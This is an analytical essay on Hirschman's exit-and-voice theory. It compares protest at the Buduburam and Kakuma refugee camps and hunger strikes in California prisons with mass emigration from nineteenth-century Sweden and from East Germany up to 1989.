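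Shimizu found that the chance to leave can make a sender's messages believable. This happens when the sender is close to leaving and the receiver badly wants to prevent it. The receiver then does nearly what the sender wants, so the sender has little reason to exaggerate. When there is only one provider, people can't leave, and those whose needs it has misjudged may have to do something painful, such as going on hunger strike, to show they aren't exaggerating.

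## Protest in refugee camps and prisons

Of existing institutions, refugee camps and prisons come closest to having a single provider that does not need the people it supplies. In a camp, aid agencies and the host government provide food, shelter and medical care to people who cannot safely go home. In a prison, the state provides everything, and leaving is a crime. The authorities in both would lose little if residents stopped working, so the formal models predict that protest will gain residents little or nothing.

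Refugees and prisoners have protested even without an alternative provider, and some have won concessions. The usual explanation is that they reached a court, a donor, the press or another outsider who could force or shame the authority into acting. If so, outside pressure partly replaces the threat of exit. Events at two African camps and in California's prisons only partly support this explanation.

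### The women's protest at Buduburam

Ghana and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, opened the Buduburam camp in 1990 for people fleeing Liberia's civil war. By 2006 more than 20,000 people lived there. *What Happens to Law in a Refugee Camp?* (2013), by the sociologist Elizabeth Holzer, draws on fieldwork before, during and after a protest there. Holzer considered Buduburam an example of the most effective camp policy in Africa, with little armed conflict and few legal limits on working or moving. Its residents were freer to leave than most refugees, but few had anywhere good to go.

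The refugees had few ways to complain. Until 1996 they elected a Welfare Council to represent them, and after that the camp's managers appointed its members. One refugee leader told Holzer that nobody dared hold the camp manager to account, for fear of arrest.

The war in Liberia ended in 2003, and from June 2007 the UN offered $100 to each adult who went back and $50 to each child. According to The Advocates for Human Rights (2009), a group of refugees petitioned UNHCR and the Ghana Refugee Board in mid-February 2008. They opposed being absorbed into Ghanaian society and asked instead for resettlement or for $1,000 each to start again in Liberia. Hundreds of people, mostly women and children, then occupied the camp's sports field for four or five weeks. *In Ghana, Liberian Protesters Fear Deportation* (Ackerman and Lambertson, 2008) puts their number at about 630.

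The protesters were asking for a way out, since meeting either demand would have lowered their exit cost. Their bargaining position differed from the one in the formal models, where people gain leverage by threatening to leave. Ghana and UNHCR would have been glad to see them go, so the women could threaten only to stay.

They also took care not to disrupt anything. One protester defended the sit-in to Holzer by pointing out that they had not blocked the main streets or even gone to Accra, the capital. The protesters addressed their placards to UNHCR's headquarters in Geneva, and hardly ever to Ghana or the camp's managers. Holzer traces this to UNHCR, which had spent years teaching that refugees were a special group under international protection. Residents concluded that they had more rights than the law gave them, since no treaty entitled them to resettlement or to money for the journey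 home.

UNHCR said it lacked the funds. A spokesperson told Ackerman and Lambertson, whose report also ran in Women's eNews, that the agency could offer only limited help. Paying $1,000 to each of 20,000 residents would have cost $20 million, compared with at most $2 million at the existing rates.

Ghana responded by sending in the police. After arrests on March 17, the authorities moved protesters to a makeshift detention center at Kordiabe. A Ghanaian human rights organization took up their case, arguing that their long detention violated the constitution, and one resident recalled that the BBC and CNN had covered their treatment. The women still did not get what they had asked for. In *A case study of political failure in a refugee camp* (2012), Holzer describes how the authorities turned the protests into "criminal acts" and the dispute ended in the hostile repatriation of thousands of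 people to Liberia. Holzer partly blames inadequate procedures for handling grievances.

Clark and colleagues' game leaves out the option of breaking up the protest, which Ghana used. If this lowers the government's payoff by $r$, the government ends up with $1 + L - r$. It then gives in to people who can't leave only if $r$ and $d$, the harm that a continuing protest does to it, are both greater than 1. A government that can break up a protest with little loss to itself will do so rather than give in, however disruptive the protest is.

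At Buduburam both numbers were probably small. The women had chosen a field inside the camp, and the lawyers and reporters who might have made the arrests damaging to the authority arrived after the police had acted. Outsiders can help only if they raise $r$ before the authority decides or can undo what it has done.

### Ration cuts at Kakuma

Kakuma, in the desert of northwestern Kenya, has taken in refugees since 1992. Together with the neighboring Kalobeyei settlement it has about 300,000 residents, mainly from South Sudan. *Rethinking Refugee Differentiated Assistance Model* (Yahya, 2025) is by a refugee who has lived there for more than a decade. There is too little rain for much farming, paid work is scarce, and refugees who find jobs earn less than Kenyans doing the same work. Most people depend on the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN agency that distributes food.

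WFP in turn depends on donors. The United States, then the largest, gave WFP's Kenyan operation $112 million in 2024 and cut off the money without warning in January 2025. Murphy, Barry-Jester and Otieno (2025) found that officials had repeatedly warned the Trump administration that the cut-off would lead to violence and death, as they reported in *After Trump Officials Cut Food Aid to Kenya, Children Starved to Death*, an investigation for the newsroom ProPublica.

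WFP soon announced smaller rations, and refugees gathered outside the UN compound in early March. Devex's *US aid cuts cause uproar over food shortages in Kenyan refugee camp* described a crowd of hundreds that was peaceful at first but later threw stones, after which police opened fire and injured four people. Eye Radio's *Kenya police sent to Kakuma camp amid days of hunger-related protests* cited a local magazine's report that thousands protested on March 3. The protesters wanted Kenya to provide basic necessities or help them return to their home countries. As at Buduburam, some people who couldn't get better treatment asked for help leaving.

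WFP suspended cash payments to more than 700,000 refugees across Kenya in June. By July it had cut rations to 32 percent of its minimum food basket, the lowest level it had ever provided there. ProPublica reported that families at Kakuma were living on 630 calories per person a day, while aid workers regard 2,100 as the minimum for an adult. At least 54 children died in the camp's hospital in 2025 with complications of malnutrition. A senior State Department official said that nobody had died because of the aid cuts.

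WFP, UNHCR and the Kenyan government had also prepared a new system, differentiated assistance. It sorted households into four categories, from the most vulnerable (Category 1) to those judged able to support themselves (Category 4), and gave food only to Categories 1 and 2. Yahya says that officials consulted refugees only after designing it. Many residents learned their category from a number stamped on the back of their ration card.

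People protested to demand that everyone get rations again. On July 28 a demonstration at Kalobeyei turned violent. AFP's *One dead, two police officers injured as protests erupt at Kakuma refugee camp* (2025) cited unconfirmed reports of at least one death. Yahya writes that protesters burned down a food distribution center, that police killed an unconfirmed number of refugees, and that the authorities imposed a curfew for weeks. After UNHCR and WFP negotiated with refugee community leaders, the new system went ahead as planned.

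According to WFP (2025), Category 1 households got 40 percent of the minimum food basket in August and Category 2 households got 20 percent. Almost half of Kakuma got no food. Rations improved over the following months.

| Period | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, before categories | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 40% | 20% | no food | no food |
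| December 2025 | 60% | 40% | 20% | nothing |
| Spring to September 2026 | 80% | 60% | 20% | nothing |

Each share is a portion of the minimum food basket, and Category 3 refugees receive theirs mostly as cash. Innovations for Poverty Action (2026), a research group that surveyed refugees at Kakuma, reports that Category 3 refugees began receiving some cash again in late September 2025. In April 2026, WFP fed 547,368 refugees across Kenya's camps at the highest of these levels (WFP, 2026).

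The timing suggests that the protests may have worked. People in Category 3 lost all their support in August and protested, and within two months they were receiving some again. But in late September the State Department also agreed to give WFP's Kenyan operation $66 million, about 40 percent less than the year before, and WFP attributes the higher rations to donor funding.

Protest may still have helped bring in the money. The American embassy in Nairobi sent at least eight cables to Washington describing hunger and predicting violence and regional instability. Kenyan officials warned the embassy that without food, refugees might migrate illegally to Europe and the United States, and that Kenya might become less willing to host them. Unrest at the camp made these warnings more believable. Protest could not get food from WFP, which had none to give, but it could have worked by giving diplomats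 an argument for funding.

The evidence for this is weak, though. The embassy was making these arguments by early May, and the deal came almost five months later. In mid-May the leaders of USAID, the American aid agency, had a request for funds. Seven advisers approved it, but according to ProPublica the agency's chief of staff did not. The State Department blamed such delays on the White House budget office, which denied causing them. Nothing in this account suggests that the July riot changed anyone's mind.

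Comparison with the other Kenyan camps does not show whether protest made a difference either. WFP applied the same categories and increases at Dadaab, a separate group of camps, although the protests in the news were at Kakuma and Kalobeyei. Protest may have had no effect, or Kakuma's protesters may have won something for everybody, which is what Hirschman's people who keep quiet and let others take the risk hope for.

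Washington failed to act even though officials who could pay for food had known the facts for months, so a simple lack of information does not explain the failure. WFP's surveys showed that nearly two-thirds of households lacked food or the money to buy it. In July a WFP official had dinner with visiting American aid officials in Nairobi and showed them plastic tubs holding each category's daily food, the last of which was empty. WFP knew the most about the shortage but could not pay for the food itself.

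Information did matter in deciding individual cases. WFP scheduled an extra distribution in September for households that had moved into a more vulnerable category through an appeals process, the Joint Recourse Mechanism. Appeals give the provider a more accurate list, which it wants, and they don't require a crowd or a reporter. Yahya, however, says the camps have no structured, accessible or timely way to appeal. With no job or income, Yahya found it hard even to file a complaint. Appeals also can't increase the total amount of food. When WFP has food for half the camp, moving one family into Category 2 uses up food that another family might have had.

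Many people left instead. FEWS NET, which forecasts famines, linked the new system to protests and to a jump in refugees returning to South Sudan, with as many as 220 crossing in a day in August (*Kenya Key Message Update September 2025*, 2025). Yahya cites a press report that about 6,000 had left. Some paid smugglers to take them back to the country they had fled. The refugees gave up a great deal by leaving, but their departure did not hurt WFP, which then had fewer people to feed.

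WFP (2026) reported that by early 2026, 60 percent of the refugees in Kenya's camps still faced "crisis" or worse hunger on the standard international scale. The higher rations had funding only until September. The Star's *World Bank raises alarm over aid cuts to refugees* (2026) described a World Bank study in which the median refugee at Kakuma got 53 percent less aid than before. According to the study, cuts in food and cash had often caused unrest in the camps. Unrest presumably did not reliably bring the money back, since the cuts continued.

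### Hunger strikes against isolation in California

Pelican Bay State Prison, near California's border with Oregon, opened in 1989. Its Security Housing Unit (SHU) kept prisoners alone in windowless cells for at least 22 and a half hours a day. The state sent people there for indefinite terms if it decided they belonged to or associated with a prison gang, even if they had broken no prison rule. By 2011, more than 500 prisoners had spent over ten years in the unit, and 78 of them over twenty.

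These prisoners had no work to refuse. They had a kind of exit called debriefing, in which a prisoner left the unit by telling officials everything he knew about the gang. This could be very dangerous, because gangs attack informers and sometimes their families. Prisoners summed up their options as parole, snitch or die.

On July 1, 2011 prisoners at Pelican Bay began refusing food. They had five demands:

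- an end to group punishment,
- an end to debriefing and changes to the rules for labeling people as gang members,
- an end to long-term solitary confinement, as a national commission had recommended in 2006,
- adequate food,
- more programs and privileges for people in indefinite isolation.

As many as 6,600 prisoners in 13 prisons joined them, by the corrections department's count. The strike lasted about three weeks. The department promised to review its isolation policy and meanwhile allowed wool caps, wall calendars and some education. Prisoners thought the review was moving too slowly and struck again in late September. Nearly 12,000 took part at the peak, according to the federal official then overseeing medical care in the state's prisons. That strike ended in mid-October, when the department offered to review the case of everyone held in the SHU for alleged gang ties.

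In October 2012 the department began these reviews under new rules that put more weight on behavior. More than half of the first prisoners it reviewed could leave isolation. The strikers' leaders objected that the new rules kept indefinite isolation and still relied on gang labels, and they called another strike.

The California prison hunger strike began on July 8, 2013, when about 30,000 prisoners refused meals in roughly two-thirds of the state's prisons. The corrections department counted prisoners as hunger strikers only after they had missed nine meals in a row, and more than 12,000 met that test. The numbers then fell quickly. When the leaders called off the strike on September 5, about 100 prisoners were still refusing food, including some 40 who had done so from the start. By then, two state legislators, Tom Ammiano and Loni Hancock, had promised to hold hearings.

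Schoppa's claim that people organize best where they can't leave fits this case well. The department had isolated men it considered the leaders of rival gangs at Pelican Bay, some of them for decades, to stop them from organizing. But their cells were next to each other, so they talked, and in 2012 they issued a joint call for an end to violence between racial groups in the state's prisons. The strike that followed crossed racial lines and included tens of thousands of people.

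Jeffrey Beard, who ran the corrections department, disputed that the prisoners' willingness to go hungry showed their complaints were genuine. In a *Los Angeles Times* article in August 2013, he called the strike a gang power play and said gang leaders had forced others to join. If he was right, the number of strikers on the first day is weak evidence of how prisoners felt. Coercion probably explains some of the early turnout, since prisoners had reason to fear the leaders, but it does not explain as well why dozens of men fasted for two months.

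A hunger strike is harder to break up than a protest on a sports field. Prison officials punished strikers and moved their leaders, but they could not make people eat without doctors and a legal justification. In August 2013 a federal judge, Thelton Henderson, allowed doctors to feed strikers near death, including some who had signed requests not to be revived. A death from starvation would have been very damaging for the state, because federal courts were already supervising its prison medical care.

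A lawsuit brought about the legally binding change. Todd Ashker and Danny Troxell, two prisoners in the SHU, had sued without a lawyer in 2009. In 2012, after the first two strikes, the Center for Constitutional Rights, a New York legal organization, and other lawyers took over the case. They argued that isolating prisoners for more than ten years was cruel and unusual punishment, and that the state gave prisoners no meaningful chance to challenge their isolation. In 2014 Judge Claudia Wilken let the case proceed as a class action.

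The two sides reached a settlement on September 1, 2015. California agreed to send people to the SHU only for serious offenses committed in prison, and for fixed terms. Gang membership alone would no longer be enough. The state also agreed to review the case of everyone held in indefinite isolation because of gang ties, and to keep nobody in the Pelican Bay unit for more than five years. The prisoners' lawyers would monitor compliance for two years. Within about a year, the state had moved nearly all of the affected prisoners into other units.

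Many of the prisoners later found that the ordinary high-security units they moved to also kept them in their cells for most of the day. Judge Wilken ruled in 2018 that this violated the settlement, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 2020. Another judge extended the monitoring after finding that the state had misused confidential informants' evidence in disciplinary hearings, but the appeals court reversed that extension in 2023. In 2022 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have limited solitary confinement to 15 days in a row.

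It is hard to say how much the strikes contributed. The department started its reviews before any court had ruled on the merits of the case, which suggests that the strikes were enough to prompt them. But the Supreme Court had ordered California in May 2011 to reduce prison overcrowding, and isolation cells are expensive to run, so the state had other reasons to empty them. The strikes probably mattered most in drawing experienced lawyers and public attention to a lawsuit that two prisoners had been running by themselves.

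### When outsiders help

California fits the outside-audience explanation best because a federal judge could order the state to change, under a constitutional rule that prisoners had standing to invoke. The Liberian women appealed to UNHCR in Geneva, which could not compel Ghana to act. Holzer notes that none of the international refugee agencies can punish a state that breaks the rules. The US government could have ended the food shortage at Kakuma with one signature, but refugees in Kenya don't vote in American elections and had no claim to bring in an American court. Publicity reached all three authorities, so it can't by itself explain why the results differed.

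Some evidence counts against the explanation. Courts and donors sometimes act without any mass protest. In 1995, long before the hunger strikes, Judge Henderson barred the state from putting seriously mentally ill prisoners in the SHU at Pelican Bay. He let it keep isolating everyone else, and the practice continued for another twenty years, although the court had full power over the prison. Authorities also make some concessions without an outsider forcing them. California handed out caps and calendars within weeks, and WFP moved misclassified families into higher categories through its own appeals process. These concessions took little from the authority or helped it meet its existing goals.

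An outside power that protesters appeal to can also cause the harm they are protesting. Refugees at Kakuma could appeal to the United States only because their food depended on it, and the crisis began when it withdrew its support. The United States could exit from WFP at any time, an option the refugees did not have. Because WFP relied on donors to feed anyone, it had to satisfy them, but neither WFP nor its donors were under similar pressure from the refugees.

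These cases are also a poor sample. Holzer notes that research on human rights activism concentrates on spectacular successes and catastrophic failures and neglects campaigns with mixed results. Protests that no reporter or lawyer noticed mostly leave no record, so we can't compare how often protest succeeds with and without an audience. The missing cases are probably mostly failures. If so, an audience would seem more necessary than we can prove from the surviving record, and protest without exit would be less successful than it looks.

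Both settings also differ from a true single provider in ways that favor the protesters. Refugees at Buduburam and Kakuma could trade, borrow and receive money from relatives abroad, and prisoners had families and lawyers who did not depend on the prison for food. The authorities answered to donors, voters, legislators and judges, while a provider that supplied the whole world would answer to nobody outside it. Even with these advantages, the women at Buduburam lost, Kakuma's refugees got part of their rations back months later for reasons that may have had little to do with their protests, and California's prisoners needed three hunger strikes and a federal lawsuit.

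## Emigration from Sweden and East Germany

Aid agencies and prison departments lose little when the people in their care leave, but Swedish landowners in the 1860s and the East German government a century later depended on the labor of people who might go. In each country a way out opened quite suddenly and most people still stayed, so we can ask what the departures did for those who remained. East Germany is closer to having a single provider, because its state employed nearly everyone and controlled most of the housing, but Sweden has better data.

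### Frost and the Swedish ports

About 1.3 million people left Sweden between 1860 and 1920, equal to a quarter of its average population in those years. Most went to the United States, which let Europeans settle freely. In 1865 more than four in five Swedes lived in the countryside, and the exodus began when frosts in the growing season then ruined a series of harvests. In 1869 alone, nearly 1 percent of the population emigrated. Emigrants wrote home and sent prepaid tickets, and up to half of those who followed traveled on tickets bought in America.

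Comparing places that lost many people with places that lost few is a poor way to learn how emigration affected politics, because harsh landlords, for example, may have both driven people to leave and kept unions weak. Karadja and Prawitz (2019) used the frosts to get around this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*.

A ruined harvest might change local politics even if nobody leaves, so the researchers could not just compare frosty districts with mild ones. They also used distance to the ports. More than 95 percent of emigrants before 1920 sailed from Gothenburg or Malmö, so although frost gave farmers everywhere a reason to go, those near the two ports could leave more easily. If frost affects politics by making people poor, that effect should be the same near the ports and far from them. The calculation removes it, leaving the extra emigration that frost caused close to a port.

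The calculation has two steps:

$$\text{Emigration}_m = \gamma\,(\text{Frost}_m \times \text{Port}_m) + \text{controls}$$

$$y_m = \beta\,\widehat{\text{Emigration}}_m + \text{controls}$$

Here $m$ is one of about 2,400 municipalities, and $\text{Emigration}_m$ is the logarithm of the number of people who left it. $\text{Frost}_m$ counts the growing-season months from 1864 to 1867 with unusually many freezing days, $\text{Port}_m$ is closeness to the nearer port, and $y_m$ is a political outcome such as union membership. The controls include frost and port closeness separately. The hat marks emigration as predicted by the first equation, and $\beta$ is the effect of emigration on the political outcome.

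A one-standard-deviation increase in the combined frost-and-port measure raised emigration over the following half century by 14 percent. Frost outside the growing season, which does no harm to crops, had no such effect. In the 2018 working-paper version of the article, Karadja and Prawitz give these estimates of what emigration did in the places people left:

| Outcome | If emigration is | Estimated effect |
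|---|---|---|
| Membership of unions and the Social Democratic Party, 1900–1920 | doubled | up 2.3 percentage points, enough to move an average municipality to the 90th percentile |
| Participation in the 1909 general strike | 10% higher | up 0.32 points |
| Left-wing vote in national elections, 1911–1921 | 10% higher | up 1.2 points, from an average of 24% |
| Turnout in those elections | 10% higher | up 0.8 points, from an average of 60% |
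| Local welfare spending per person, 1919 | doubled | up 1.1 kronor, or 40% of the average |
| Voluntary switch to representative local government, 1919 | doubled | up 4.7 points |

The last row concerns how rural municipalities governed themselves. They had made decisions at town meetings, which the local elite could easily dominate because many votes were open and only about 12 percent of those eligible attended. From 1919, small municipalities could choose to elect representatives by secret ballot instead. Municipalities with more emigration were more likely to do so, and they still voted further to the left in the elections of 1998 to 2014.

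Welfare spending is the most informative measure of what people won. In 1918 the rich still had up to forty times as many votes as others in local elections, yet spending was already higher where more people had emigrated. Wealthy voters there were apparently choosing to spend more on the poor. The spending result is one of the shakier ones, and it is not statistically significant when Karadja and Prawitz measure spending in plain logarithms.

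Emigration may have led more workers to join the 1909 strike, which involved some 300,000 people, but the unions lost. Smaller strikes had been more successful. In a government count of 748 strikes between 1863 and 1902, employers gave in to 47 percent and compromised in another 32 percent.

### Scarce workers or a believable threat

Emigration might have helped those who stayed by making workers scarce, so they could ask for higher wages. It might also have made employers believe that the remaining workers would leave too, which is the mechanism Hirschman had in mind. Farm laborers' wages grew faster between 1860 and 1910 in the counties that lost more people, but either mechanism could explain this.

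Karadja and Prawitz found little sign of a lasting shortage. By 1890 the municipalities with high emigration were not significantly smaller than the others, because fewer of their people moved elsewhere in Sweden and women there had more young children. But the threat to leave was real. More people emigrated from these places in years when the American economy was further ahead of Sweden's, so residents seem to have been considering emigration all along.

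The option to emigrate mattered because employers could fire, evict and blacklist anyone who joined a union. An earlier draft by Karadja and Prawitz (2016) describes Ljusne, a company town where the main employer owned every building and banned political and union organizing. In 1906, after a clash with the local Social Democratic club, he fired its leading members and others faced eviction if they stayed active. More than a hundred workers left for America. One activist later said that the world had seemed to hold only two places for them, "Ljusne or America".

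The national press covered the story, which embarrassed the owner, Count Walther von Hallwyl, a member of the upper chamber of parliament. When the plant closed in 1907, the company announced pensions for its older workers. But nobody in Ljusne won the right to a union this way. Emigration worked there as insurance, letting people take risks they would otherwise have avoided. It is harder to establish whether it also frightened employers into concessions.

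Politicians noticed the departures. Landowners complained of losing labor, and others worried about losing conscripts. Some members of parliament wanted to restrict emigration, but a public commission recommended improving conditions so that people would want to stay, in a 21-volume report of 1913. Unions treated emigration as a tool, and Stockholm unions ran English classes and helped members leave.

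The effect of emigration on union and party membership kept growing during the First World War, when emigration itself fell. Karadja and Prawitz suggest that established unions could attract members without relying so much on the threat to leave. If they are right, the option to leave might matter most while people are first organizing, and an organization it protected could survive after that option is gone.

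Employers also adapted to having fewer workers. *Mass Migration and Technological Change* (Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz, 2022) found that places with more emigration produced more patents and used more capital in both farming and industry, which it attributes to high labor costs after emigration. Sweden's new industries needed workers, who joined unions. But a threat to leave also gives a provider a reason to automate jobs, and the people who held those jobs have less leverage once it does.

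Karadja and Prawitz considered other explanations. If emigrants had been sending American ideas home, free churches and temperance lodges, which had strong American links, should also have grown, but they did not. Conservatives may have been more likely to emigrate, leaving behind a more left-wing population, but this would explain only about half of the effect on the left-wing vote even if every emigrant would have voted against the left.

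The more serious challenge concerns the method. In 2020 the Stockholm University economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom pointed out that about 30 percent of Swedish emigrants are missing from the data, and argued that the frost-and-port measure picks up other differences between places. Karadja and Prawitz replied in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"* (2020) that their tests showed no bias from the missing emigrants and that his preferred controls removed most of the variation the method needs. Pettersson-Lidbom's later comment, *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), added objections about internal migration and the calculation of statistical significance, and found no link between emigration and politics after making corrections.

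The dispute is partly about how much information the data contain. The study covers some 2,400 municipalities, but the frost measurements for the 1860s come from only 32 weather stations, so neighboring municipalities share the same readings. With so few independent comparisons, reasonable changes to the controls can overturn the results, and it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures. The Swedish case also does not show emigration weakening the labor movement, whereas MacDonald's figures seemed to show this for rural Italy. Karadja and Prawitz themselves cite Anelli and Peri, who found that emigration from Italy after the 2008 financial crisis held back political change.

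### East Germany with a way out through Berlin

The German Democratic Republic, founded in the Soviet zone in 1949, lost about 250,000 people a year to West Germany in its early years. West Germany regarded them as its own citizens, so they had a right to stay there. In 1952 the East German government made emigration illegal and sealed the border between the two states. But people could still travel to East Berlin and cross into the western half of the city.

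In June 1953 the East German government raised work quotas, which meant more work for the same pay. Building workers in East Berlin walked out, and by the next day strikes and demonstrations had spread to several hundred towns. Soviet tanks put down the uprising and dozens of people died. The government withdrew the new quotas, but it also arrested thousands.

In 1953, East Germany had its largest protest until 1989, even though the way out through Berlin was still open and more than 300,000 people left that year. The see-saw view, in which exit reduces protest, would have predicted a quiet year. But discontent severe enough to drive out hundreds of thousands could also bring many of those who remained into the streets. The option to leave didn't protect the protesters either, because although the government needed its workers, it could rely on the Soviet army, which didn't need them, to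 put down the protest.

In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) cites Bertolt Brecht's poem about the uprising, in which Brecht asks whether the government might find it simpler to dissolve the people and elect another. By 1961 about three million people had moved from East to West since the end of the war. Many were young and well educated, and their departure was damaging the economy. In August 1961 the government built a wall around West Berlin. Swedish politicians had also worried about emigration and debated restricting it, but they dropped the idea.

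### Exit visas and ransomed prisoners

Emigration fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 people a year after the Wall went up. There was little protest for most of the next three decades, contrary to the idea that people who cannot leave will protest instead. Tietzel and Weber (1994), in *The Economics of the Iron Curtain and the Berlin Wall*, argue that banning exit allowed the state to suppress opposition effectively. Someone who can take a train to the West has less to fear from a demotion or a police file than someone who has to stay and live with it. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, describes a "niche society", a national case of silent non-exit in which people withdrew into private life and kept their opinions among friends.

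The East German government never closed the border entirely. It let some people leave, mostly on visas, as a safety valve. Officials rejected first applications by default to see how determined the applicants were. Applicants and their family members often lost their jobs or university places. Some applicants quit work, stayed away from elections or tied white ribbons to their car antennas to show that they would never settle down.

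Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, coded more than 20,000 pages of declassified files to study individual applications to leave East Germany. Active opponents of the government were more likely to get permission, but also more likely to be punished for applying. Pensioners were more likely than others to get permission, and professionals were less likely.

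The policy therefore reversed the logic of Hirschman's argument, in which the threat to leave gains people a hearing because the provider would miss them. East Germany identified the people it would miss and kept them from leaving. A doctor's wish to leave might have given the government a reason to listen, but doctors were the least likely to get visas. Opponents who could leave had no leverage, since the government was glad to have them go.

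Between 1963 and 1989, West Germany also paid for the release of about 33,000 political prisoners, mostly in goods, at a price that reached nearly 96,000 marks per person. Many of them were in prison for trying to escape, so East Germany could jail people for trying to leave and then profit from their departure. The payment could exceed the value of the taxes and labor the state lost, in which case a citizen's threat to leave put no pressure on the state.

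Expelling a critic sometimes caused the East German government more trouble than keeping him. In 1976 it stripped the songwriter Wolf Biermann of his citizenship while he was on tour in West Germany. About a dozen prominent writers and artists, including the novelist Christa Wolf, who had no intention of leaving, signed a public protest.

Emigration became a larger problem for East Germany in the 1980s. The country needed foreign credit, and West Germany arranged two loans of a billion marks each on conditions that included easier emigration. The Soviet Union, which wanted a disarmament agreement with the West, also pressed East Germany to make humanitarian concessions. A decree of September 1983 allowed anyone with family abroad to apply for a visa. Applications rose from about 10,000 a year to 57,600 in 1984, when 74,000 people left. The government hoped that letting many people leave at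 once would end the demand to emigrate.

Letting people leave East Germany in 1984 did not reduce the demand to leave. Pfaff quotes an internal report warning that every permitted exit produced one or two new applicants. Each person who left gave friends and relatives a contact in the West and an example of how to get out. At first, crime fell in the counties that had lost the most people, as officials had hoped. But from 1987, attempts to cross the border illegally rose steeply in those counties. Nationally, prosecutors recorded an average of 5,000 such attempts a year before the 1984 wave and more than 13,200 afterward.

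Officials had been rewarding protest by giving opponents a better chance of a visa, so people who wanted to leave had a reason to become opponents. Hirschman notes a similar case in Cuba in the 1880s, where slaves used a new law to sue their masters and win their freedom. The historian Rebecca Scott called it "voice in pursuit of exit". The women at Buduburam did much the same when they demanded resettlement or money to go home. Such protest can work if the provider wants the protesters gone, but it doesn't help people who intend to stay.

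### The Hungarian border and the Leipzig demonstrations

In May 1989 Hungary's reformist Communist government began taking down the fence on its border with Austria. East Germans could travel to Hungary on holiday, and many went there that summer and did not return. On September 11 Hungary let them cross freely, and tens of thousands did so within weeks. Others climbed into the grounds of the West German embassy in Prague and stayed until the East German government agreed to send them west by train. As the trains passed through Dresden in early October, thousands of people tried to reach the station, and some fought the police.

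These crowds were leaving and protesting at the same time. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that collective exit is often the only collective action available to ordinary people under authoritarian governments. Occupying an embassy, for instance, required many people to coordinate and attracted foreign press attention.

The demonstrations in Leipzig grew out of weekly prayers for peace at St. Nicholas Church. In early September some people there chanted "We want out", while others answered "We're staying here". On some accounts the two groups marched separately. Activists told Hirschman in interviews in 1992 that "We're staying here" could mean that they would stay even though they did not like it, or that the government would not get rid of them. He also found that demonstrators surrounded by police sometimes shouted "We want out" to demand a way through the cordon.

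On October 9 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, many of them afraid that the police would shoot, but the police held back. Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist, counts thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations from September 25 to December 18, which peaked at more than 300,000 people on November 6. Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971, resigned on October 18. On November 9 a party official mistakenly announced that new travel rules applied at once, crowds went to the checkpoints in Berlin, and the guards let them through.

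### Hirschman changes his mind

Hirschman had usually described exit and voice as alternatives, with more of one meaning less of the other. He thought this fitted East Germany for most of its history, when critics went west and organized dissent stayed weaker than in Poland. But in 1989 exit and voice increased together and brought down the government. Hirschman credited Detlef Pollack, a sociologist of religion in Leipzig who had watched the events firsthand, with pointing out that this conflicted with his model.

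Hirschman's explanation in his 1993 essay was that emigration had changed from a private matter into a public event. In the wave of 1984, as a Protestant bishop lamented, people left secretly and quietly, and their neighbors might notice only an empty flat. In 1989 everybody could watch on West German television as crowds left, which forced those who had meant to stay to ask why so many others couldn't bear to.

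Loyalty therefore helped turn emigration into protest. People who were attached to the country and wanted to reform it took the exodus as a reason to speak up. Loyalty had a different role in Hirschman's 1970 account, where it kept members inside long enough to complain about decline.

The essay explains what happened in one country, in one autumn. It doesn't tell us how many departures stir people up and how many leave nobody to march. Pfaff and another sociologist, Hyojoung Kim, took up that question in 2003 by comparing emigration and protest across East Germany's counties, and Pfaff's book develops the work. They reasoned that departures push protest in both directions. They show those who stay how widespread discontent is, and give them something to rally around. But they also take away likely protesters and break up the friendships through which people persuade one another to turn out.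 The simplest curve with this shape is

$$P = aX - bX^2,$$

where $P$ is the amount of protest in a county, $X$ is the share of its people who leave, and $a$ and $b$ are positive. Protest rises with departures until $X = a/2b$ and falls after that. Pfaff and Kim found such a pattern, in which moderate emigration went with more protest and very heavy emigration with less.

The finding reconciles Hirschman's early and late views, since each describes one side of the curve. If the Swedish method of using frosts holds up, it gives stronger evidence about causes than this finding does. The same grievances probably drove people both to leave and to march, and counties differed in how easily people could reach the border and whether protesters could meet in a church. A county could also fall on the right-hand side of the curve because people who had already decided to leave saw no point in marching.

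Pfaff also claims more generally that people living under a highly centralized state with effective surveillance need some trigger from outside the political system, such as an exodus, before they can mobilize. East Germans had grievances before 1989, but they had no safe way to learn how many others shared them until they saw the scenes from Hungary.

### Soviet restraint and the growing crowds

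By the logic of Clark and colleagues' game, Hungary's decision made leaving a good option for millions of people whom the East German government needed, so the government had to start listening to them. This fits the broad sequence of events, in which the leadership ignored its critics until September and gave way on one point after another in October and November. But the protester in the game will leave if ignored, while many of those in Leipzig were promising to stay, and their leverage came from other people's departures.

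On October 3 the government suspended visa-free travel to Czechoslovakia, which closed the last easy route west. According to the game, this should have ended the protesters' leverage and sent them home, but six days later the crowd in Leipzig was several times larger. Perhaps nobody believed the closure would last. Or perhaps, as Hirschman first argued, people who could no longer leave were more willing to protest, and by then they had seen how many others felt the same way.

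Another explanation is that the Soviet Union chose not to intervene. It had used tanks against the East German uprising of 1953, and in 1989 it still had several hundred thousand soldiers in the country, but the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev kept them in their barracks. East Germany's leaders could have ordered their own forces to shoot, and that June they had publicly approved of the Chinese government's killing of protesters in Beijing. Without Soviet restraint, Hungary would hardly have dared to open its border, and the Leipzig demonstrations might have ended as the 1953 uprising did. But Soviet restraint applied to the whole bloc and had begun before that autumn, so it does less to explain why the protests started in September than why they survived.

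Lohmann has argued that the demonstrations grew through an informational cascade. Each person knows a little about how bad the government is and can't safely ask what others think, but everyone can see the size of Monday's crowd. If more people turn up than expected, and they look like ordinary citizens instead of known dissidents, others conclude that the government is widely disliked and join in the following week. This explains well how the crowd grew from a few thousand to more than 300,000 in six weeks, and why it grew after October 3. It doesn't explain why the first few thousand came out, and the exodus is the likeliest cause. The explanations are therefore compatible, with exit mattering most at the beginning.

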